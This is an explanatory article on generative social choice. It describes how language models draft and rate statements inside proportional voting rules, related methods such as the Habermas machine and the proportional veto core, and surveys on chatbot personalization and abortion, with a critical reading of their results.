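# Generative Social Choice: Using Language Models to Write Statements That Represent a Population

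## Open-ended questions, voting theory and the OpenAI grant

Generative social choice is a method for condensing many people's free-text opinions into a short list of statements, or slate, that represents their views in proportion to how many people hold them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes candidate statements and predicts how well each participant would say a statement captures their view. A voting algorithm then selects the statements for the slate. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich, most of them then at Harvard, introduced the method in 2023 and tried it on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

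Generative social choice takes its name from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In the usual setting, an election, each voter ranks or approves alternatives from a short list fixed in advance, and a rule picks the outcome. Because every part of this process is explicit, theorists can prove what a rule will and will not do. However, voters can only choose from what is on the list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which nobody could vote for an arrangement between the status quo and a clean break, even if such an arrangement might have drawn wider support. Participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, allows many more combinations, but only of projects that somebody has already proposed.

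No such list exists for the question of how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. Someone could draft five options, but the drafter would settle much of the matter before the vote. Governments have handled such questions through citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of residents meets, discusses and writes recommendations on subjects such as climate policy or electoral reform. In a revised manuscript of their paper, Fish and colleagues write that deliberation, unlike voting, does not scale well and comes with no guarantee about its outcome. Trained facilitators are expensive, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that cognitive limits make good discussion difficult in large groups.

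### Comments as candidates

Online platforms had already partly avoided the need for a fixed list of options by letting participants write their own. On Polis, an open-source system that the Taiwanese government has used in making rules for ride-sharing, participants write short comments and mark whether they agree with comments by others. When there are thousands of comments, the platform has to select a handful that show what people think, and the method of selection matters a good deal.

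Halpern, Kehne and colleagues observed in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) that this is the same task as electing a committee by approval votes, with comments as the candidates and agreement as approval. Each voter marks all the candidates they find acceptable, and the voting rule uses those votes to fill k seats.

The main list that Polis displays ranks comments by support, which can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment on the list comes from the larger group's set. Polis also has a procedure that groups like-minded participants and picks comments typical of each group, but it does not rigorously guarantee representation.

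Committee elections have better rules. Proportional approval voting, for example, gives a committee credit for each member that a voter approves: 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The rule picks the committee with the highest average credit per voter. In the 51–49 split with four places to fill, four comments from the majority's set score 0.51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 1.06. Three from the majority and one from the minority score 1.425, and two from each score 1.5, so the even split wins. Rules of this family satisfy justified representation, which means that if a group is large enough to deserve a seat and its members all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves someone on the committee.

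These rules require data on which comments each participant approves, and on Polis most of that data is missing. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and each participant voted on an average of 10.57 of them, about 5%. Halpern and colleagues proved that the missing votes are a serious problem for any method that decides in advance which comments to show to whom. For example, suppose the committee has two seats, half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. Fair representation requires comment 1, but all three comments have 50% support, so the votes can't distinguish them unless some participants vote on at least two of them. For certain committee sizes, such a method requires a number of participants that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments, which is impractical.

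Their own algorithm adapts as votes come in. It keeps a provisional committee of comments and shows them to arriving participants alongside other comments. It estimates how much each of the others would add to the proportional score, and swaps one in when the gain is large enough. The number of votes required grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but steeply with the size of the committee. On data from Polis and Reddit, the algorithm found approximately representative committees from few votes, but it can choose only among comments that participants wrote.

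### Every possible statement as a candidate

Fish and colleagues replaced the fixed list of candidates with every possible statement. Gölz explained the benefit to OpenAI staff and other researchers in a September 2023 talk, recorded in the demo-day transcript *Democratic Inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023). With a fixed list, a group can object to a slate only if a statement on the list would have united them. A slate can pass this test fairly easily, because the list may contain no such statement. When every possible statement is an alternative, the group has far more grounds to object, so a slate that withstands all objections is correspondingly better.

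Nobody can vote on an endless list, so the method must generate new alternatives and work out what participants think of statements they have never seen, which older voting procedures did not do. A language model can draft a statement for a particular group after reading what its members wrote, and it can predict a person's reaction to the draft from that person's written opinions.

Each ability had precedents. Researchers working on "virtual democracy" had trained models to predict how stakeholders would judge dilemmas in kidney exchange, food rescue and autonomous driving, but the options were always fixed in advance. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues had fine-tuned a language model to write a single consensus statement for a group. Fish and colleagues instead allow several statements that express distinct opinions, and they use the model within a voting rule whose properties they can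 prove.

### The two queries

The voting algorithm takes as input only the list of participants and the number of statements, k, that the slate should hold. It gets everything else through two kinds of request to the language model. U is the universe of well-formed, on-topic statements, and uᵢ(a) is the rating participant i would give statement a for how well it captures their view.

A discriminative query, DISC(i, a), returns uᵢ(a). A generative query, GEN(S, r), takes a group of participants S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is greatest:

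GEN(S, r) = the statement a in U that maximizes the r-th largest value among { uᵢ(a) : i in S }

The number r is how many members of the group the statement has to please. Suppose five participants would rate three statements from 0 to 4 as follows.

| Participant | Statement a | Statement b | Statement c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

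With r = 1, only the highest rating in each column counts, and the query returns statement a, which suits participant 1 perfectly and hardly anyone else. With r = |S|, here 5, only the lowest rating counts, and the query returns statement c, which nobody dislikes much but nobody finds quite right. With r = 3, it returns statement b, which three people rate at 3. The algorithm uses values of r in this middle range. It starts with r equal to the number of participants divided by the number of statements it will select, so for 100 participants and five statements, it first looks for a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible.

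The generative query is very demanding because it requires the best statement that anyone could write, and no practical check can confirm that a given answer is the best. Chooi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, use a much simpler generative query that draws a random statement from a fixed source, such as a language model with a set prompt. They describe the queries in the earlier work as "much harder to implement".

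In the first version of the paper, the discriminative query returned only approval or disapproval, and the generative query looked for the statement with the most approvals. Wüthrich said at the demo day that one reason for moving to several levels was that, with only two, the wording of the question largely determines what counts as approval, so a small change of phrasing can switch people between approval and disapproval.

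### Proofs and measurements

Fish and colleagues call language models and social choice theory "an odd couple", because the theory relies on proofs and nobody can prove much about what a language model will write. They therefore split the design of a democratic process into two parts. In the theoretical part, they assume that the model answers both kinds of query without error (the perfect-query assumption) and prove that the algorithm then returns a representative slate. In the empirical part, they implement the queries with a real model and measure how close its answers are to the ideal ones.

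The split makes evaluation easier. It is hard to tell from reading a slate of five statements whether it is fair to a whole population, but researchers can check a predicted rating against the rating the person actually gave. The two parts also correct each other. An algorithm in the first version needed a generative query that could exclude statements already on the slate, but in the experiments the model kept producing near-identical statements despite instructions to avoid repetition. The generative query in the revised manuscript has no such exclusion.

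The team describes the theorems as "future-proof" because language models will answer the queries more reliably as they improve, bringing real slates closer to what the proofs guarantee. This is reasonable, since the proofs do not depend on any particular model, but it is less certain for the discriminative query, where part of the error may come from the participant's text. Somebody who wrote three sentences about chatbots may have given no hint of how they feel about personalization for children, in which case a stronger model could not recover their opinion either.

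### The OpenAI grant and its aftermath

The chatbot question came from OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Published on May 25, it announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Applicants could choose from a list of policy questions or write their own, and OpenAI encouraged questions that needed more than a yes or no answer. The first question on the list was how far the personalization of assistants like ChatGPT should go, and what boundaries it should have. OpenAI expected each team to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 20. It said the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. At the end of the announcement, OpenAI thanked Procaccia, among others, who later received a grant with his colleagues.

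OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reviews the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. It credits the Generative Social Choice team with a method that presents a few key positions and shows the range of opinion while finding some common ground. Another team's experience illustrates why that might be useful. In its sessions, a small group always objected strongly to any restriction on what AI assistants may answer, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group firmly opposed. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. No voting rule can fix these problems, because even a slate that is perfectly proportional to a sample can misrepresent the public or go out of date.

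OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team, which was to build a system for feeding public input into its models and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Results would most naturally appear in the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people that led directly to some modifications. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a larger exercise. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each ranked four ready-made chatbot responses to a series of prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the researchers used disagreements between the two sets of rankings to propose changes, some of which OpenAI adopted.

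This exercise has the same broad purpose as the grant program but a different design. Participants chose from a fixed list of responses, and the researchers concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared. They left disagreement among participants, which is the starting point for proportional representation, to later research. Neither document mentions generative social choice, the slate on chatbot personalization or the grant teams, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to democratic inputs only in general terms. Tyna Eloundou worked on both the grant program and the later survey, and the slate may have informed discussions inside the company. However, OpenAI's published accounts contain no evidence that the slate or the method was used in any model policy.

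### Versions of the paper

*Generative Social Choice* has appeared in several versions, and two people who cite it may have different experiments in mind. The September 2023 preprint tests the queries on three existing datasets and has no survey of its own. The November version added a survey on chatbots, in which 100 US residents gave their opinions and a new sample of 100 rated the slate. Fish and colleagues presented the work at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in New Haven in July 2024, and it takes up one page of the proceedings. The March 2025 preprint replaces the chatbot survey with one on abortion. Procaccia's publication list gives the *Journal of the ACM* as the venue of the final version, which supersedes the conference paper.

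| Date | Form | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Preprint | None |
| November 2023 | Revised preprint | Chatbot personalization |
| July 2024 | Conference proceedings, page 985 | Single-page entry |
| March 2025 | Revised preprint | Abortion |
| 2026 | *Journal of the ACM* 73(2), pages 1–52 | Journal version of the work |

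## What makes a set of statements representative

Proving that a slate is representative requires an exact condition for representativeness. Fish and colleagues adapted theirs from justified representation (JR), which Aziz, Brill and colleagues introduced for committee elections in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). With n voters and k seats, a group is large enough to deserve a seat if it has at least n/k members. A committee fails JR if all members of such a group approve the same candidate but none of them approves anyone on the committee.

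Aziz and colleagues proved that a committee satisfying JR exists for every set of ballots, but JR is a weak condition. In an example from Fish and colleagues, a slate of three statements must represent three people. Persons 1 and 2 approve statements a and a′, and person 3 approves b and b′. The slate {a, b, b′} satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one statement on it, even though two of the three statements are approved only by person 3.

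The usual remedy is extended justified representation (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues also introduced. If a group is large enough for ℓ places and its members all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve at least ℓ candidates on the committee. Persons 1 and 2 can claim two of the three places, so EJR rules out {a, b, b′}.

EJR works less well with ratings, where the standard version adds up a person's ratings for everything on the slate. In another example from Fish and colleagues, two people share two places:

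| | Statement a₁ | Statement a₂ | Statement b | Statement b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The slate {b, b′} gives each person a total of 4, while {a₁, a₂} gives each a total of 3. EJR therefore rules out the specific statements a₁ and a₂ in favor of the vaguer b and b′, although a₁ and a₂ describe these people's views much more closely.

### Balanced justified representation

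Fish and colleagues' own condition, balanced justified representation (BJR), assigns each participant to a single statement. Write ω(i) for the statement assigned to participant i. A slate satisfies BJR if there is an assignment ω that gives every statement n/k participants, rounded up or down, and for which no group S, statement a in U and rating level θ meet all three of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k;
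- uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for every i in S;
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S.

A group large enough to fill a place can thus object if all its members rate the same statement, on the slate or not, at or above some level, while ω assigns each of them to a statement they rate below that level.

BJR gives the intended result in both examples. With {a, b, b′}, either person 1 or person 2 ends up with a statement they reject. Because n/k is 1, that person can object alone. In the two-person example, each person can insist on the statement they rate 3, so only {a₁, a₂} passes.

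The condition assumes that each statement expresses a whole viewpoint on the topic, so a participant needs one that fits, and several that partly fit are not enough. This makes sense when the purpose is to find out which positions people hold, but less so for short comments like those on Polis, where one person's view may be spread over a dozen comments. If statements express separate points, adding up each participant's ratings is reasonable and EJR becomes the more natural standard. Fish and colleagues accept that this choice is legitimate, but argue that it would produce vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about the distribution of opinion.

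A rule can also avoid assigning people to statements without adding up ratings. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a condition called reward PJR+ to choose k chatbot responses. If a group is large enough for ℓ places and all its members rate some unselected response at t or higher, then at least ℓ of the selected responses must each get a rating of t or higher from at least one member of the group. In the two examples, this condition also rejects {a, b, b′} and accepts only {a₁, a₂}. Under reward PJR+, a response counts toward a group's share if just one member rates it at t or higher, whereas BJR considers how all the people assigned to a statement rate it.

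### How the algorithm builds a slate

The algorithm, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, starts with all participants in a pool and repeats three steps k times:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement whose r-th highest rating in the pool is greatest, where r is n/k rounded up.
2. Add that statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people in the pool who rate the statement highest, and remove them.

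If n/k is not a whole number, the earlier rounds each remove one more person than the later ones. With 103 people and five places, the first three rounds remove 21 people each and the last two remove 20 each.

Process 1 generalizes Greedy Approval Voting, which repeatedly picks the candidate with the most approvals among voters who do not yet have a representative, then removes everyone who approves that candidate. Process 1 removes only n/k people each time, as does a variant that Aziz and colleagues describe. If a large group likes the first statement, some of its members therefore remain in the pool and can be represented by another statement.

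Take four people and two places, so that n/k is 2:

| | Statement a | Statement b | Statement c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second-highest rating, all four people | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second-highest rating, persons 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Statement a wins the first round, and persons 1 and 2 leave the pool. Statement b wins the second round, so the slate is {a, b}. Person 3 prefers c, but one person is too small a group to object. The slate {a, c} also satisfies BJR, because only person 4 does badly under it. The slate {b, c} violates BJR because persons 1 and 2 both rate a at 3 or higher and rate nothing on that slate above 2.

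The proof that Process 1 always satisfies BJR assigns each person to the statement chosen in the round that removed them, so every statement gets n/k people, up to rounding. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement a′ at θ or higher. The process eventually removes everyone, so some round is the first to remove a member of this group. The whole group is still in the pool when that round starts, so a′ has at least r ratings of θ or higher. The query returns the statement with the greatest r-th highest rating, so that statement also has at least r ratings of θ or higher. The round removes at most r people, those who rate the returned statement highest, so everyone removed rates it at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group cannot object.

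This argument holds whether or not anyone has written a′ down. The guarantee covers every possible statement because the query searches all of them, so the guarantee depends heavily on the perfect-query assumption.

### Which groups can still lose out

Equivalently, BJR holds if, for every statement and every level θ, fewer than n/k people rate that statement at θ or higher but rate their assigned statement below θ. With 100 participants and five places, at most 19 people can be in this position.

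If 19 people share a distinctive view, BJR therefore guarantees them nothing, and all 19 may end up with statements they rate at the bottom of the scale. With 20 people, BJR guarantees only that at least one of them gets a good enough statement, and the other 19 may be no better off. Larger groups have more protection. If 40 people would all rate the same statement at θ or higher, at least 21 of them must get a statement they rate that highly, and if all 100 would, at least 81 must.

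A group's claim is also limited by the best statement that all its members would accept. If forty people reject the mainstream positions for forty different reasons, that statement may not be very good. The level θ is the same for everyone, so a 3 from one person counts the same as a 3 from another, and people who rate generously will appear satisfied sooner.

BJR also doesn't require the statements to differ. Fish and colleagues allow repetition deliberately, because if two fifths of a population have identical views, two identical statements may represent them properly. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adapts BJR to choosing among opinions that participants wrote, and adds a version, DiverseBJR, that also promotes diversity.

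Some stronger conditions can't always be met. For example, sometimes no slate can give a good statement to every member of every large enough group with a shared statement. Suppose there are six people and three places on the slate, so a group of two is large enough, and person 1 shares a different statement with each of the other five. Three statements can satisfy at most three of those five people.

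Fish and colleagues considered another strengthening, which drops the common level θ and lets a group object whenever every member prefers some other statement to their assigned one. They show that this can be impossible too, again with six people and three places. The six form two trios with no interest in each other's statements, and the ratings within each trio run in a circle:

| | Statement a | Statement b | Statement c |
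|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With three places on the slate, at least one trio gets no more than one of its statements. If that statement is a, persons 2 and 3 prefer b. If it is b, persons 3 and 1 prefer c, and if it is c, persons 1 and 2 prefer a. Every slate therefore faces an objection. BJR avoids this problem because an objection needs a common level. When the slate contains a and ω assigns person 2 to it, persons 2 and 3 can't object at level 1, because person 2 already gets 1 from a, or at level 2, because person 3 rates b at only 1.

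### A single statement for everyone

A slate can represent opposing groups without reconciling them, but sometimes a population needs one statement that nearly everyone can accept. In the four-person example above, statement b is the obvious candidate because everyone rates it 2, while two people give statement a the lowest possible rating.

The best-known system for this task is Google DeepMind's Habermas machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 participants. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner. The system produces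 four winners this way, the members rank them, and the Schulze method picks one. Members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often converged.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the first round of statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. Chooi and colleagues object that these results are averages over many groups and don't guarantee protection for any particular minority. The Schulze method is majoritarian. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, even if 49% of the group consider it the worst option.

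They propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and smaller groups need a larger share. For example, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. In the four-person example, if a, b and c are the only alternatives, persons 3 and 4 can block a because they are half the participants and both prefer two thirds of the alternatives to it. Persons 1 and 2 can block c in the same way, so only b is in the core.

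With infinitely many possible statements, "70% of the alternatives" is meaningless until someone specifies how to count them. Chooi and colleagues measure shares by a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model with a fixed prompt. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Any group larger than 1% of the population can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral summaries. By contrast, the Schulze method treats identical candidates as one, so if everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable, a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win.

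The core therefore depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If half the participants prefer one statement and half prefer another, only the statement the model writes slightly more often is in the core. A model that rarely wrote anything a minority liked would leave that minority almost no power to block. Chooi and colleagues say the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the participants, and suggest, for example, picking one at random and asking the model to write from that person's perspective.

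An infinite set of alternatives may also leave the core empty, so "Generative Social Choice" adds a tolerance, ε, to the share a group needs in order to block. Its algorithm draws a batch of statements, asks a random participant which one they like least, deletes it, and repeats until one is left. The required numbers of statements and questions both grow roughly as 1/ε² and do not depend on population size. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, because telling apart two nearly balanced distributions, or two nearly balanced electorates, takes about that many samples. However, for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula for this guarantee requires about 10,800 statements, far more than anyone could read.

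Much smaller samples were enough in their simulations. For each of six political topics, they had gpt-5-mini play 100 voters with different personas, writing a statement for each voter and ranking all 100 statements. They gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the smallest ε at which the winner belonged to the core for all 100 voters, so lower values are better. A veto-based rule averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic. The Schulze method did worse, averaging between 0.0030 and 0.0108, but even the highest figure, for abortion, corresponds to ignoring only about one voter in a hundred.

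Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write a common-ground statement directly. They describe the results as better than many standard rules, including Schulze, but on average Schulze did better than the best of these methods on four of the six topics. The exceptions were abortion and policing. When the electorate consisted only of conservatives, the model's statements on abortion became much worse:

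| Method (average ε on abortion) | All voters | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model given the personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Only the model that had descriptions of the voters did better than a random statement. This suggests that a model's output may reflect what the general public would accept, even when the voters are quite different. Because a language model also simulated the voters, the experiment shows how the rules behave on plausible rankings but not how real people would react.

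Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build fairness into the process of writing a statement. They criticize both the Habermas machine and generative social choice for letting an opaque model decide which statements are considered. In their method, a language model prompted with each participant's opinion scores every possible next piece of text, and a search looks for the statement that scores highest for the least satisfied participant. In three test scenarios, the method's statements scored better for the least satisfied participant than the Habermas machine's did. However, the researchers evaluated the search with the same kind of score it optimized, and they found that such scores correlated only fairly weakly with people's actual ratings.

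They also prove a proportional guarantee, but for a lottery over statements. No group could use its proportional share of the probability to get a lottery that is at least as good for all its members and better for at least one. They have no comparable guarantee for a single statement.

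## The surveys on chatbot personalization and abortion

Fish and colleagues tested the method on real opinions in two surveys with the same design. In each, a first group of 100 US residents, the generation sample, answered open-ended questions and rated a few example statements. A language model and Process 1 turned their answers into a slate of five statements, which a second group of 100, the validation sample, then rated. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people.

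| | Chatbot survey | Abortion survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 1–2, 2023 | August 8–9, 2024 |
| Language model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Example statements | 6 | 5 |
| Comparison slate | None | Five statements from a single prompt |

In the abortion survey, participants described how often they thought about the subject, whether abortion should be legal, where their beliefs came from and which cases left them unsure. They then summed up their position in three sentences. Finally, they rated five example statements, which GPT-4o had written without seeing any responses, and explained each rating. Participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words and took a median of 26 minutes.

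The team recruited participants on Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched both samples to the US population by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. Both samples were younger than the population. The team recruited 110 people for each sample to leave room for exclusions. In total, they removed four submissions that showed almost no effort and nine that a language model appeared to have written, including one that contained the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

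### Predicting a participant's rating

For the discriminative query, the team gave GPT-4o a participant's written answers and their ratings and explanations for the example statements. The prompt then presented the new statement as the next survey question, and the model predicted the participant's response. The scale had seven levels, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), with "well" at the midpoint, 3, and "excellently" at 5. Most of the levels were favorable so that participants could distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that closely matched their view.

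The model gives a probability for each level, and the query returns the average. For example, if the model puts 60% on a rating of 5 and 40% on 4, the query returns 4.6. Averages produce fewer ties than whole numbers, which helps when Process 1 picks the 20 people who like a statement most.

To measure accuracy, the team hid one example statement at a time and compared the predicted rating with the real one. Over 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 levels. Process 1 depends only on which ratings are higher, so the team also checked their order. When two real ratings differed, the predictions ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were correct 83.3% of the time for two people rating the same statement and 87.4% for one person rating two statements, so their accuracy did not come only from identifying popular statements or generous raters.

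Some of this accuracy probably came from the example ratings rather than from what participants wrote. Two of the five examples were pro-choice, and participants' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. When the team hid one of these ratings, the other was still in the prompt and made the hidden one much easier to predict. The predictions may be less accurate for a statement that resembles none of the examples.

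*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) used the public data from both surveys to test how well a participant's text alone predicts their preferences. It used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. For each participant, it took two statements that the person had rated differently and checked whether the preferred one was closer to the participant's own writing. OpenAI's embedding model was right 79.6% and 74.5% of the time on the two sets of abortion data, but only 56.1% of the time on the chatbot data. All seven models in the main comparison did worse on chatbots than on abortion. Embedding models capture much less of a text's meaning than GPT-4o does, but the gap suggests that what people write about chatbots is a weaker predictor of which statements they will prefer.

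### Writing candidate statements

The generative query was harder to build. The team tried the obvious approach of putting everyone's opinions into one prompt, along with r, the number of people the statement has to please. They could not get the model to maximize the r-th highest rating this way. For example, its statements did not seem to depend enough on r.

The team noticed that the query combines two tasks. The model has to find r people who could agree on something, and then write a statement for them. It was good at the writing but poor at choosing the people. They therefore used a clustering algorithm to find like-minded groups and had the model write a candidate for each group. In the abortion survey, this worked as follows:

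1. GPT-4o summarized each participant's answers as lists of short points.
2. The team drew 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rated how well each one fitted each participant. Participants with similar ratings counted as like-minded.
3. The clustering algorithm divided everyone still in the pool into groups of 20. The program also formed two groups of five and two groups of ten, each around a randomly chosen participant.
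4. For each group, GPT-4o listed the points of agreement and disagreement, then wrote a statement in the first person that aimed to satisfy the least satisfied member.
5. The discriminative query predicted how everyone in the pool would rate each candidate, and the candidate with the highest 20th-highest rating won.

The summaries were originally used to fit information about 100 people into GPT-4's limited input. The team kept them for GPT-4o, which could take in much more text, partly because summaries might make the model less sensitive to people's writing styles.

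The first round produced up to nine candidates, and any left over could still be chosen in later rounds. Two of the five statements on the final abortion slate were left over from an earlier round, and two others came from groups of ten.

Standard embeddings would have been a simpler way to find like-minded people, but Blair and colleagues found that they often reflect wording more than opinion. A group chosen this way might share vocabulary but not opinions, which would make it a poor starting point for a common statement. In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A standard model placed this closer to a copy edited to say the opposite on both points than to a paraphrase that kept the original view. Across 875 such test cases, four standard models placed the paraphrase closer between 6% and 48% of the time. The researchers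 designed these cases to mislead the models, which did better than chance on ordinary data.

To test the writing step, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's statement for each group with the members' own three-sentence statements. Group members preferred the generated statement to one by a random peer 74.5% of the time, according to the predicted ratings. On a stricter measure, which counts only the least satisfied member's rating, a single generated statement beat all four human ones in 61.1% of groups, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than theirs. The best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%.

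The researchers also tested the search for like-minded groups. In each of 50 trials, they drew 80 participants and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate very highly. A candidate statement written for one group of ten was enough in about half the trials, but was sometimes poor. When they wrote candidates for four such groups, the best one almost always came close to the maximum.

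In both tests, GPT-4o wrote the statements and also predicted how people would rate them. If it overestimates how much people like its style, the results are too favorable. Taking the best of four makes this worse, because a statement can be chosen due to a prediction error. The participants whose opinions went into the statements never rated them, so the human ratings come from the validation samples.

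### The chatbot slate

Four of the five statements on the chatbot slate concern privacy or user control, and the other, S4, concerns truthfulness. In the validation sample, 75 of 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly", and another 18 said "mostly". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia write in the follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), that the slate "faithfully represents the views of the US population" on the topic.

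The survey does not support so strong a conclusion, partly because the team used the validation ratings to assign 20 people to each statement, then reported those same ratings as the result. This raises the scores even if the statements have no special connection to the people assigned to them. Suppose participants ignored the text and tossed a coin for each of the five statements, rating it "perfectly" on heads. Only half of all ratings would be "perfectly", but about 97 of 100 people would give that rating to at least one statement, and the matching could assign nearly all of them to such a statement. Each group would also seem to prefer its own statement, because the ratings determined who joined which group.

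Matching people to statements after the fact is reasonable when checking for BJR, which only requires that some balanced assignment works. However, it makes the 93% hard to interpret without a second slate scored the same way, and the chatbot survey didn't include one. Few people object to privacy or to control over their own data, so five sensible statements written without any survey might also have scored well.

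The team defends the repetition by saying it reflects what people said. In the generation sample, 72 of 100 participants had raised privacy or user control themselves. At 20 people per statement, that would justify 3.6 of the five places, so four statements is about right. BJR also allows repetition in this situation.

This is a good argument that the theme deserves a large share of the slate, but someone who mentions privacy may not want a statement mainly about it. The model may also have drifted toward a theme that offends nobody, which would have produced a similar slate. The high ratings fit both explanations.

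### The abortion slate

Abortion is a harder test because a statement that pleases one side usually alienates the other. Three of the five statements on the slate (S1, S2 and S4) say in very similar terms that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. S3 says it should be illegal in most cases because life begins at conception. S5 opposes abortion as birth control but would allow it when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. It also calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

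To check these proportions, the team counted how many people in the generation sample had rated each example statement highest. If a person's top rating was tied, the team split that person's count between the tied statements.

| Position of the favorite example | Participants | Places in proportion | Statements on the slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, a woman's decision (two examples) | 59.7 | 2.99 | 3 |
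| Legal only in certain circumstances | 17.0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Illegal | 15.0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Legal in the first trimester, restricted afterward | 8.3 | 0.42 | 0 |

The repetition is easier to justify here than on the chatbot slate because the three similar statements correspond to a bloc of almost exactly 60 people. The group that favored a first-trimester limit has no statement of its own, but it is far too small for BJR to guarantee it one.

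This time the team also made a comparison slate by giving GPT-4o the complete responses of all 100 participants in a single prompt and asking for five statements. Two of these support legal abortion, one supports it up to a certain point in the pregnancy, one supports a ban with exceptions, and one supports a ban in all cases. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order, and the team used the same method to match people to each slate separately.

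| Validation sample of 100 | Process 1 slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied group found | 5 | 9 |

The matching also raises these scores, but it does so for both slates. The ratings also show disagreement. The mean across all ten statements was only 2.74, and the people assigned to S3 were very critical of the three pro-choice statements. A slate that covered only one side could not have received ratings in the top two levels from 84 people.

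The difference between the slates is much less impressive. The means differ by 0.16, a total of 16 rating levels across 100 people. The Process 1 slate did at least as well at every level of the scale, but Fish and colleagues report no significance test or confidence interval for the comparison. They do give intervals for their tests of generated statements. With one sample of 100 people and one slate from each method, the result could easily be partly luck.

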